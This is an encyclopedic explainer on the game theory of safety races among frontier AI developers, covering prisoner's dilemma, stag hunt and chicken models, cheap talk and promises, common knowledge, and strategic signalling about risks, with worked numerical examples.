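# Communication and alliances among competing AI developers in safety races

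## The race between AI developers as a game

A safety race is a contest in which companies that build advanced AI can get ahead of one another by taking less care. The contestants develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, with Chinese companies close behind. Many people who run or work at these companies believe that such systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because their makers lose control of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and so increase those risks. A developer may therefore want every company, itself included, to slow down and test more, but still refuse to do so alone. Whether rivals can escape this situation by talking or forming alliances depends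 on what each stands to gain and lose. The usual tool for analyzing this is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

Part of the prize is commercial. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of lightly regulated companies competing for market share and investors' money, and notes that Anthropic was advertising a $30 trillion market as it prepared to go public. Being first can also give a company a lasting lead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the usual reasons: the first company can patent its inventions or keep them secret, its customers find it costly to switch, and it can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else. They also concede that latecomers sometimes do better, because they can copy the leader's research and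 know more about the market. A race to the bottom is less likely where the first-mover advantage is weak, because speed is worth less.

Being careful slows a developer down because safety and speed compete for the same resources. A cautious developer tests at length, delays a release until it is satisfied with the results, and sometimes abandons a project. Safety research, capability research and services for paying customers all use the same chips, as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, so computing power used for one is unavailable to the others. Racing means developing at full speed and accepting the resulting loss of safety, while restraint means giving up some speed for safety.

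Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. In 2019, Askell and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that regulators, courts and customers penalize established industries for their failures. They judged those pressures to be weaker in AI. Buyers can hardly tell how safe a model is, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cause more damage than the company could pay for. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, but the last two problems remain.

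### Two developers and one prize

A game has players, a set of options for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome. If the outcome depends on chance, the payoff is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A best reply is the option with the highest payoff for a player, given what the others do. When every player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, no player can gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this combination a Nash equilibrium, or an equilibrium for short. A dominant strategy is an option that is a best reply whatever the other players do.

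Suppose two equally capable developers compete for a prize worth 10, and the loser gets nothing. If both show restraint, each wins half the time and expects 5. If only one races, it wins nine times in ten. Racing also risks a disaster that wipes out both developers' payoffs. If the probability of disaster is d1 when one developer races and d2 when both do, the lone racer expects 9 × (1 − d1), its restrained rival expects 1 × (1 − d1), and two racers expect 5 × (1 − d2) each. The type of game therefore depends on d1 and d2.

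| d1 | d2 | Both restrain | Lone racer | Its restrained rival | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Stag hunt |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Chicken |

With risks of 0.2 and 0.4, racing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the rival does. A developer that races gets 7.2 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and 3 instead of 0.8 if the rival races. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy, so both developers race and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, but when both betray, both do worse than if they had kept quiet.

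At 0.5 and 0.75, a developer that races alone expects 4.5, less than the 5 it would get by matching its rival's restraint. But if its rival is racing, it still does better to race, expecting 1.25 rather than 0.5. The game therefore has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and both developers prefer joint restraint. Such a game is called a stag hunt, after a tale of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

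The switch happens when a lone racer neither gains nor loses by racing, which is when 9 × (1 − d1) = 5, or d1 = 4/9 (about 0.44).

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. The race takes this form when the danger is tolerable if one developer races but close to fatal if both do. With d1 at 0.2 and d2 at 0.9, each developer wants to race if the other holds back, but one that is certain its rival will race does better to yield, for a payoff of 0.8 against 0.5. In equilibrium one side races and the other yields, so each has a reason to appear committed to racing. For d1 = 0.2, the game becomes Chicken once d2 passes 0.84. With d1 at 0.5 and d2 above 0.9, restraint is the dominant strategy for both developers, so there is no race to prevent.

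The example leaves out any harm to the public. A disaster costs the developers their expected prize and no more.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Most formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016. In its model, developers choose how much care to take, rather than choosing between two options.

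In the game, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity runs from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

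Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, where e is how much more the team values its own success than a rival's. But the cut also adds d to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions.

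If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so less capable teams take more risk. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, also capped at 1. A leader with a narrow lead cuts its precautions until the runner-up has nothing to gain by cutting its own further.

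The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2, meaning that the possible spread in capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping all precautions:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

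More enmity and more teams both increase the risk here. A larger µ lowers it throughout, because skimping on safety helps a team little when capability decides the race. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that the risk rises as teams know more about capabilities. There are exceptions. When both µ and enmity are low, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. And when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely beats a large field. In the cases that Gan calibrates in a much later model, total risk also rises as companies join the race.

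The result about information is a problem for the hope that rivals can make the race safer by communicating, but it concerns only knowledge of how far along each team is. Teams in the model do not share their intentions and cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, merging projects and agreeing to leave the equilibrium when the race looks especially dangerous, but they did not model any such agreement. They also capped enmity at 1, so that a disaster is never worse than nothing and a rival's victory is never worse than a disaster. Much of the later argument depends on how bad a disaster is for the players themselves.

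### Which game the developers are playing

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the American laboratories increasingly agreed that none of them could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had just described the same "intense competitive pressure" in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, also classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, but it classifies the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

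Evidence of competitive pressure, such as complaints about it, does not show whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a developer that slows down alone does badly in both. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals were holding back. It would still race in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it would hold back too.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, derive an exact condition. The players are two countries, with the United States and China in mind, and each chooses whether to keep to a baseline pace or accelerate. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks) receives A, and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline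 while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of coming first. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the shared danger.

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and the game is a stag hunt, a type of coordination game.

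The same rule applies to the two-developer example. With A = 10, B = 0 and x = 0.1, the gain from racing alone is 4, and the lone racer's expected loss from disaster, 9 × d1, reaches 4 at the same 4/9. The threshold falls as the loser's share rises. If the loser gets 5 instead of nothing, the dilemma turns into a stag hunt at a d1 of about 0.21.

Chicken hardly arises in the RAND model. Once one country accelerates, both bear c whether or not the other accelerates, so the other may as well accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two countries accelerating created more risk than one. That assumption seems more natural for companies that each train their own systems, any of which could go wrong, so the example has separate values for d1 and d2.

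Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the strongest case that restraint can serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. If the winner keeps control, it receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − W, where W measures the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a harm of C, which may be greater than the value of a safe win. The model also includes the capability gap between the states and their uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

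Applying the model's formulas to two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale) gives two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Above about 8.9, each pauses even when the other races. Between those values the game is a stag hunt, labelled Trust. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less certain to bring victory. Unequal states can produce another outcome, labelled Subversion. If one leads by slightly more than a sprint can make up, and C is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. This is a bad sign for any pact that relies on the front-runner's good example.

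A state may count the loss of its population as many times worse than losing a race, but a company that cares only about profit cannot lose more than everything it has, so its C is near zero. At that value, the formulas predict a race unless racing carries a risk of around one half. Askell and colleagues regard the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case, since people with consciences and families run these firms. That is fair, but the outcome then depends on how far those people can act on their fears against their investors' wishes. Roussel and colleagues have only indirect evidence that governments' C is rising, from open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes. These show concern but not what a government would give up. The states in their model also cannot choose to continue more slowly and carefully, which is what most developers who talk of restraint have in mind.

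Gan's model of competing companies is less encouraging. In its baseline, full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, yet three companies still go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms every human scientist in 18 months. A common rule on research spending would extend that to 69 months. Going faster improves a company's own odds of winning, but the company counts only its own share of the danger this adds. However, Gan set the strength of the incentive to win so that companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how strong that incentive must be for companies to race that fast despite such a risk, but it leaves open whether they would.

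Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise a different objection in *Against racing to AGI*. They accept that the payoffs described by supporters of racing form a prisoner's dilemma, but argue that those payoffs are wrong. In their view, racing raises several risks, the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think, and racing makes the other side more likely to race. The last point applies to races in which each side can observe and respond to the other, because when both sides choose once and simultaneously, neither choice can influence the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race with such responses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where mutual restraint can last among self-interested firms if the danger is high enough.

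### What makes cooperation likelier

Nobody has measured the payoffs of real developers, so it is more useful to know what would move them from one game towards another. Askell and colleagues consider a developer that is unsure what its rival will do. It should cooperate if cooperation has the higher expected payoff, given the probability p that the rival cooperates too. In the example's stag hunt, the expected payoff is 5p + 0.5(1 − p) for cooperating and 4.5p + 1.25(1 − p) for racing, so cooperating is better when p is above 0.6. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the value of p.

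Five things can then favour cooperation: more trust (a higher p), more to gain from joint restraint, less to lose from restraint when the rival races, less to gain from racing when the rival is restrained, and more to lose when everyone races. Small changes in the payoffs can matter a good deal. If a restrained developer whose rival races received a payoff of 1 instead of 0.5, the confidence it needs that its rival will show restraint would fall from 60 percent to about 33 percent. Close competition works against cooperation, because a small cut in safety is then more likely to decide who wins.

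Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not vice versa. More trust can be enough to produce cooperation in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it achieves nothing until someone changes the payoffs. Askell and colleagues also admit that their two-way choice between cooperating and defecting is too simple for real companies, which can invest more or less in safety, neglect it unintentionally, and honestly disagree about whether a rival has kept its word.

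Developers may disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose one of them puts the disaster risks at 0.2 and 0.4 while the other puts them at 0.5 and 0.75. Racing is the dominant strategy for the optimist. The pessimist would hold back if its rival did, but it knows the optimist will race. It therefore compares a payoff of 0.5 from holding back with 1.25 from racing, and races too. Greater trust would not help, because the pessimist is right about what the optimist intends. For both to hold back, the optimist would have to revise its view of the danger or face different payoffs.

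## When a costless promise changes what rivals do

Suppose now that the two developers agree about the danger and can talk before they choose. One tells the other that it will hold back. The promise is not binding, and the rival cannot check it at the time. Economists call such messages cheap talk because the words do not directly affect anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that they can still affect payoffs a great deal if somebody acts on them. The messages considered here are about what a developer intends to do. Talk about hidden facts, such as how capable an unreleased model is, raises other problems.

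### Babbling

Game theorists model talk by adding a stage to the game in which one or both players send a message before they act. The enlarged game always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the listener ignores the messages because they are unrelated to the speaker's plans, and the speaker has no reason to make them match because the listener ignores them. Neither can gain by changing course alone. Talk therefore never removes an equilibrium of the original game. In a stag hunt, for example, two developers can promise each other restraint and then both race, and each will have made the best choice given what the other did.

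Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but think babbling is often an absurd prediction. In their example, a firm has one demanding job and one easy job, and an applicant knows how able she is. She and the firm both want her in the job that suits her, so she tells the truth and the firm believes her. Babbling is possible here too, but only if the firm treats a plain English sentence as noise. Real listeners start from what the words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

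*Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* takes another way out.

The 2020 paper excludes an equilibrium if the players could talk again and agree to move to one they both prefer. This would exclude joint racing in the stag hunt. But the test assumes that players will play the equilibrium they agree on, which is the point in dispute.

### Two tests of a promise

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement of intent. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise that passes both tests is highly credible, but one that is not self-committing is not credible.

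In the prisoner's dilemma, with disaster risks of 0.2 and 0.4, a promise of restraint is not self-committing. A rival that believes the promise still gets more by racing (7.2) than by holding back (5). The speaker expects this, so it races too and gets 3 instead of 0.8. Even if the rival responded by holding back, the speaker would break its promise to get 7.2. Talk therefore doesn't change what the developers do when they play only once.

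Farrell and Rabin add two qualifications. Real prisoners can threaten each other, which changes the payoffs. And in experiments with moderate stakes, many people behave as if they would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one, so for them the game is not really a prisoner's dilemma. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) also finds that cheap talk can support cooperation in the dilemma, but it models a population on a network in which some players base their choice on the other player's signal. If deliberating this way lowers their payoffs too much, these players die out and the ordinary dilemma returns.

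In Chicken, a self-committing promise can still be useless. With risks of 0.2 and 0.9, a rival that believes a promise of restraint will race. The speaker will then keep its word, because it gets 0.8 by yielding and 0.5 by racing, but the rival wins the race. Each developer would rather announce that it will race. If both do so and mean it, they get 0.5 each.

In the stag hunt, with risks of 0.5 and 0.75, a rival that believes the promise holds back. The speaker then gets 5 by keeping its word and 4.5 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, because a developer that means to race also wants to be believed. It gets 4.5 if its rival holds back and 1.25 if its rival races.

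This failure does not depend on the particular numbers. A developer that means to race is more likely to win if its rival holds back (90 percent rather than 50 percent here), so it will always want the rival to hold back, as long as a second racer does not make disaster less likely.

Developers competing for one prize have a motive to lie about their plans, but players in some stag hunts do not. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) defines the game so that the safe option gives the same payoff whatever the others do. A hunter who plans to catch hares therefore gains nothing by persuading someone else to hunt the stag.

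### How much a promise has to achieve

In the stag hunt, a promise works only if it makes the listener at least 60 percent confident that the other developer will hold back, because that is when holding back becomes the better choice. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) gives the general rule in a model of conflict between two groups. The threshold is the loss from being the only one to hold back, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from joint restraint. For the developers, the loss is 0.75 and the gain is 0.5, which gives 60 percent.

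Suppose that before any talk, the listener thinks its rival is 40 percent likely to hold back, so it plans to race. A promise to hold back can change its mind only if developers that mean to hold back are more likely to make one than developers that mean to race. If every developer that means to hold back would promise, along with a fraction f of those that mean to race, the listener's estimate after hearing the promise should be 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6f). This is at least 60 percent if f is at most 4/9. The promise can therefore work even if many developers that mean to race would lie, but it has no effect if all of them would.

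### Aumann's argument

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that all of them would. His example, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), is a two-person stag hunt. If both hunters go after the stag, they get 9 each. If only one does, he gets 0, while the other has the rabbits to himself and gets 8. If both hunt rabbits, they get 7 each. If p is the probability that the other hunter goes after the stag, hunting stag yields an average of 9p and hunting rabbits yields 8p + 7(1 − p). A hunter therefore has to be at least 87.5 percent sure that the other will go after the stag before doing so himself.

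A hunter who has decided on rabbits still wants the other to hunt stag, because he then gets 8 instead of 7. He will therefore promise to hunt stag, just as an honest hunter would. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, imagine the listener thinking, "He would say that anyway." The listener learns only what the speaker wants him to do, which he could already work out from the payoffs.

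In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave priority to the equilibrium that is better for everyone. According to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), Aumann's argument led Harsanyi to drop that rule by 1995 and rely on risk dominance alone. In a symmetric game with two options, the risk-dominant option is the best reply to a rival that is equally likely to choose either. With a threshold of 60 percent, that option is racing.

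Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument forceful but suspected that talk would still do much to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. They compare the situation to price-fixing, where one of two competing firms proposes that both cut output, and each plans to punish cheating by returning to full production. The proposal is self-committing if the firms are patient enough, but it is not self-signalling, because a firm that intends to cheat also gains when its competitor cuts output. By Aumann's reasoning the proposal should be harmless, yet antitrust law discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law.

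Charness traces the disagreement to where each side starts. Aumann starts with a speaker who has already decided what to do and asks what that speaker would say. The other side starts with a speaker who has just made a promise and asks what that speaker should do if they expect to be believed. In the developers' stag hunt, a developer that is more than 60 percent confident that its promise will make the rival hold back does best to keep its word, so the rival is right to believe it. But if the developer expects disbelief, it races, and the disbelief is justified. Both outcomes are consistent with rational play, so rationality alone does not determine whether talk works. Laboratory tests of Aumann's argument have given mixed results.

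### Promising before and after the decision

Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the answer depends on whether the speaker chooses its message or its move first. He found Aumann's criticism compelling when the speaker has already chosen its move, but thought the matter unclear when it has not.

Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, turn this suggestion into a theory. They assume that a listener believes a set of possible messages whenever every message in the set could be both true and believed. Suppose a developer that has not yet decided what to do announces that it will race. If the rival believes it, the rival races, and racing is then the developer's best choice. If the developer instead announces restraint and the rival believes it, restraint is the developer's best choice. Either announcement would come true if believed, so the rival can believe whichever it hears, and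 the developer announces restraint because that leaves it better off.

The result changes if the developer has secretly made its choice before it speaks. A developer that has chosen to race would lose by admitting it, so it claims to be holding back. The listener can no longer believe every message, and the talk rules out no equilibria. Zultan (2013) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the speaker as two selves, one that acts and one that sends the message.

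For AI companies, this makes early promises worth more than late ones. If a company has not yet committed its chips to the next training run, its promise can still change its own decision, because the promise changes what it expects rivals to do. A company that has secretly started the run is hiding a decision it has already made. Rivals often cannot tell which kind of company they are dealing with, and a large company may have made part of the decision months earlier, when it signed contracts for computing power.

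Schlag and Vida also assume that listeners believe whatever they consistently can, which is much of what Aumann denied. They think this willingness comes most naturally to people who know each other. The heads of a few laboratories may know each other, though familiarity can also breed distrust.

A small penalty for lying would help the optimists. Charness cites a theoretical result by Hurkens which implies that even a slight dislike of sending a false message should lead players to the better equilibrium. In the developers' stag hunt, suppose that a developer loses 0.25 if it breaks its promise, perhaps because some of its staff resign. It will then keep its promise if it thinks its rival is at least 40 percent likely to hold back, rather than at least 60 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma the penalty would have to exceed 2.2, because a developer gains that much by racing whatever its rival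 does.

### What talk can settle

Talk is most useful to players who already want to cooperate and need to know how. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues who want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Without talking, they might both go to the station, the obvious place to meet, and get a payoff of 1 each. If one names a good restaurant, they get 3 each. The announcement passes both tests, since the speaker wants to go wherever the listener expects her and has no reason to mislead him.

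Developers that are ready to hold back face a similar choice over what holding back means. They might test models before training finishes or only before release, and they might limit computing power or measured capabilities. If a standard is valuable only when all developers use it, and they don't much mind which one it is, one developer can settle which standard they use by announcing its choice.

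Agreeing is harder if each developer prefers the standard closest to its own practice. Suppose a shared standard is worth 2 to the developer that proposed it and 1 to the other, and failing to agree is worth nothing to either. Each developer's announcement would be credible by itself, but if both speak at once and name different standards, neither announcement settles the choice. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way to let each other pass. Bargaining can use up much of what the players would gain from agreeing, but Rabin showed that the loss has a limit. With enough rounds of talk, in any plausible equilibrium, each player expects at least what it would get from the other's favourite equilibrium, because it can give in and let the other choose.

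Talk can also help players move from a bad equilibrium to a better one, if a better one exists. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that one exists for states racing to superintelligence, because the dangers make the race a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In Roussel and colleagues' model, talk between two equal states matters only in the middle range of harm, where the race is a stag hunt. Below that range both states race whatever they have told each other, and above it both pause even without a promise.

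### Who speaks, and who hears it

When developers are choosing a standard, it helps if only one of them speaks, because nobody can contradict it. In the stag hunt, however, the speaker must also consider whether the listener believed it. The speaker keeps its promise only if it is at least 60 percent sure that the rival will hold back, and it has little evidence of that if the rival is silent. A promise from the rival helps if the speaker believes it.

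But even an exchange of promises can leave doubts. Each developer will hold back only if it is confident that the other will, so each must also be confident of the other's confidence, and so on without end. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on at every further level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their teacher will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. When one of them says so aloud, they learn nothing new about the teacher, but each now knows that the others know. A public pledge can do the same for developers that were each privately willing to slow down. When other AI executives publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, every company at least knew that the others had heard the endorsements.

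Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 how much can go wrong without common knowledge. His example works with the two developers' payoffs. Suppose both believe they are in the prisoner's dilemma, until one learns that the risks are really 0.5 and 0.75, which makes the game a stag hunt. That developer e-mails the news to the other. Their computers automatically confirm every message that arrives, including confirmations, but each message has a small chance of getting lost.

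A developer that has heard nothing races. If the sender gets no confirmation, either its message or the confirmation was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because the rival sends a confirmation only if the message arrives. The sender therefore thinks it less than 50 percent likely that its rival knows about the stag hunt. That is below the required 60 percent, so the sender races. A rival that got the message but no reply to its confirmation reasons the same way about the sender. The argument repeats at every step, so both developers race however many confirmations they have exchanged.

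Rubinstein noted that no one would expect this of real people, who would surely go ahead after a few confirmations. The philosopher Harvey Lederman attributes the result to the assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. If each thinks it likely enough that the other might go ahead against its own interest, a finite number of messages can suffice. Other theorists replace common knowledge with common p-belief, which requires only that everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p, that everyone gives at least the same probability to everyone's doing so, and so on. Developers probably do not need certainty at every level, but the example shows why a pledge that all of them hear together is worth more than a series of private assurances.

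Publicity can do harm when pledges fail. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, members of two groups meet generation after generation, and some groups always choose conflict. Free messages carry no information in the basic version, so the model uses reassurances that require the sender to give something up. When these stay private, they make conflict between peaceful groups less likely to begin, but do not shorten it once it has begun. If they sometimes leak, later generations can learn from them, and a leaked success can lead to permanent peace, while a leaked failure can lead to permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore favour public pledges where audiences will build on a single success, and private channels otherwise.

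### More than two developers

The philosopher Brian Skyrms notes in *The Stag Hunt* that cooperation is harder with many hunters than with two. Suppose a single racer removes the benefit of everyone else's restraint, and a developer still needs to be 60 percent sure that nobody will race. If its rivals decide independently, it must be about 77 percent sure of each rival when there are three developers in all, and 88 percent when there are five. Assurances that would be good enough between two companies would then fail among five. The requirement is less strict if restraint remains worthwhile when one or two companies race, as it can in Carlsson and van Damme's version, where the payoff from cooperating rises with the number who cooperate.

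Five developers also form ten pairs, and companies that talk privately in pairs do not learn what the others have heard. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all together, and finds that coordination can still fail.

It also matters which companies talk to which. The political scientist Michael Chwe studied people deciding whether to join a revolt, and his example carries over to four developers that are each willing to hold back if at least three of the four do. Each knows how willing its own contacts are, but not the others. If the four are linked in a square, each talks to two others and so knows of three willing companies, including itself. That is enough, but it does not know whether its contacts have also found enough, so nobody holds back. If the same four links instead connect three of the developers to one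 another and the fourth to only one of them, the three have common knowledge that they are willing. They can then hold back together, even though the fourth, which knows about only one of them, goes on racing.

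## Sharing private information about risks and capabilities

Besides promising what they will do, developers make claims about facts that their rivals cannot see, such as how dangerous a new model looked in testing, how far ahead its maker is, or how much its maker wants to win. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access while helping others to patch them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", as Ding (2026) recounts in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. Whether or not that description was fair, a company that wants to impress customers or slow its rivals down has a motive to exaggerate a danger.

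### Exaggerating a danger

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of such talk. In it, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, the receiver chooses an action that affects both, and their interests partly differ.

Suppose the danger of a new kind of model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only one developer knows it. The developer sends its rival a message, and the rival then chooses a level of caution, also between 0 and 1. The rival wants its caution to match the danger, and its loss is the square of the difference. The developer benefits if the rival slows down, so it wants the rival's caution to exceed the danger by a fixed amount b, called its bias. The developer's loss is the square of the difference between the rival's caution and that higher level. The rival knows b.

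Exact reports cannot be an equilibrium. If the rival took them at face value, the developer would add b to each one, and the rival would learn to subtract it. But the developer can truthfully report which of a few broad categories the danger falls into. The rival responds to each report with a level of caution equal to the category's midpoint. At the boundary between two categories, the developer must be indifferent between the two reports, so the caution it wants there (the boundary plus b) must lie halfway between the rival's two responses. This makes each category wider than the one below it by 4b. For N categories to fit between 0 and 1, b must be less than 1/(2N(N − 1)).

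With a bias of b = 0.05, the developer's reports can distinguish at most three categories of danger (the limit on b is 0.083 for three categories and 0.042 for four). The categories divide at 0.13 and 0.47, and the rival responds with caution of 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A report of low danger is fairly precise, because the developer would rather not make it. But even a small known bias makes reports of high danger the least precise, and here they cover more than half the scale. A developer that discovers a danger of 0.95 cannot raise the rival's caution above 0.73, because it would have sent the same message at 0.5.

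The messages still cut the rival's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. Once the bias b reaches 0.25, though, no information gets through, and babbling, where messages carry no information, is an equilibrium at any b. Sobel and Crawford show that before the sender learns the facts, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most categories. The bias also hurts the developer itself. With three categories its average loss is 0.018, but the loss would be only 0.0025 if it could bind itself to report the exact figure. So even a developer inclined to exaggerate has a reason to want its claims checked.

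The example assumes that the rival wants to be as careful as the danger warrants and knows how much the developer exaggerates. A developer that wanted its rival to stop no matter how safe the technology was would give the most alarming report every time, so the rival would learn nothing from it.

### How much a rival wants to win

The stag hunt in the earlier sections assumed that developers know each other's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show what can happen when they don't. Their model has two governments deciding whether to build new weapons, but the same structure fits two developers deciding whether to race. Racing lowers a developer's payoff by an amount only that developer knows, which could reflect money, conscience or fear of a disaster. If both hold back, each gets 0. A developer that holds back while its rival races suffers a large loss.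 One that races alone makes a small gain, minus that private amount.

Suppose a developer's cost of racing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the loss from being left behind is 20, and the gain from racing alone is 0.1. The 1 percent of developers whose cost is below 0.1 race whatever their rival does. The rest would hold back if they were sure their rival would too.

But they can't be sure, and a 1 percent chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 0.2. Together with the small gain from racing alone, this makes racing the better choice for every developer with a cost below about 0.3, or 3 percent of them. A 3 percent chance of facing a racer is an expected loss of 0.6, so developers with costs below about 0.7, or 7 percent, also race. The share then rises to 15, 31 and 62 percent, and finally to everyone. The developers work through all these steps before anyone acts, because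 each knows that the other is reasoning in the same way. Both always race, even though in 98 percent of pairings neither is a determined racer.

The fear spreads to every developer if, for every cost c, the share of developers with a cost below c is at least c divided by the loss from being left behind. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. When it holds, joint racing is the only equilibrium, however rare determined racers are. If fewer than 20 percent of developers had costs below 4, the fear could stop spreading, provided that the gain from racing alone was small enough. Fear is therefore most damaging where developers know least about each other's motives. The spread of fear also depends on both sides being unsure of each other's costs. When everyone knows one developer's cost, an equilibrium with joint restraint almost always exists if that developer is very probably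 reluctant to race and determined racers are rare enough.

Talk seems unlikely to help because, as Aumann argued, every developer has a motive to claim that it is peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race still results if the developers keener to race simply admit it and the others say they are not keen. But developers also want to know what their rival will do, and those with middling costs want this most. A more complicated equilibrium relies on this difference in how much they want to know. In the example, it divides developers as follows:

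| Cost of racing | Share of developers | Message | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.72 | 7% | "I will hold back" | Races |
| 0.72 to 1.85 | 11% | "I will race" | Holds back if the rival also said it would race; otherwise races |
| Above 1.85 | 81% | "I will hold back" | Holds back if the rival said the same; otherwise races |

No developer gains by changing what it announces. The developers keenest to race claim to be peaceful because that gives them the best chance of racing against a rival that holds back. The most reluctant also say they are peaceful because they mostly want to avoid a race, and they accept some risk that their rival is lying. Those in between are too keen on racing to accept that risk, so they announce that they will race, which lets them be sure of doing the same as their rival.

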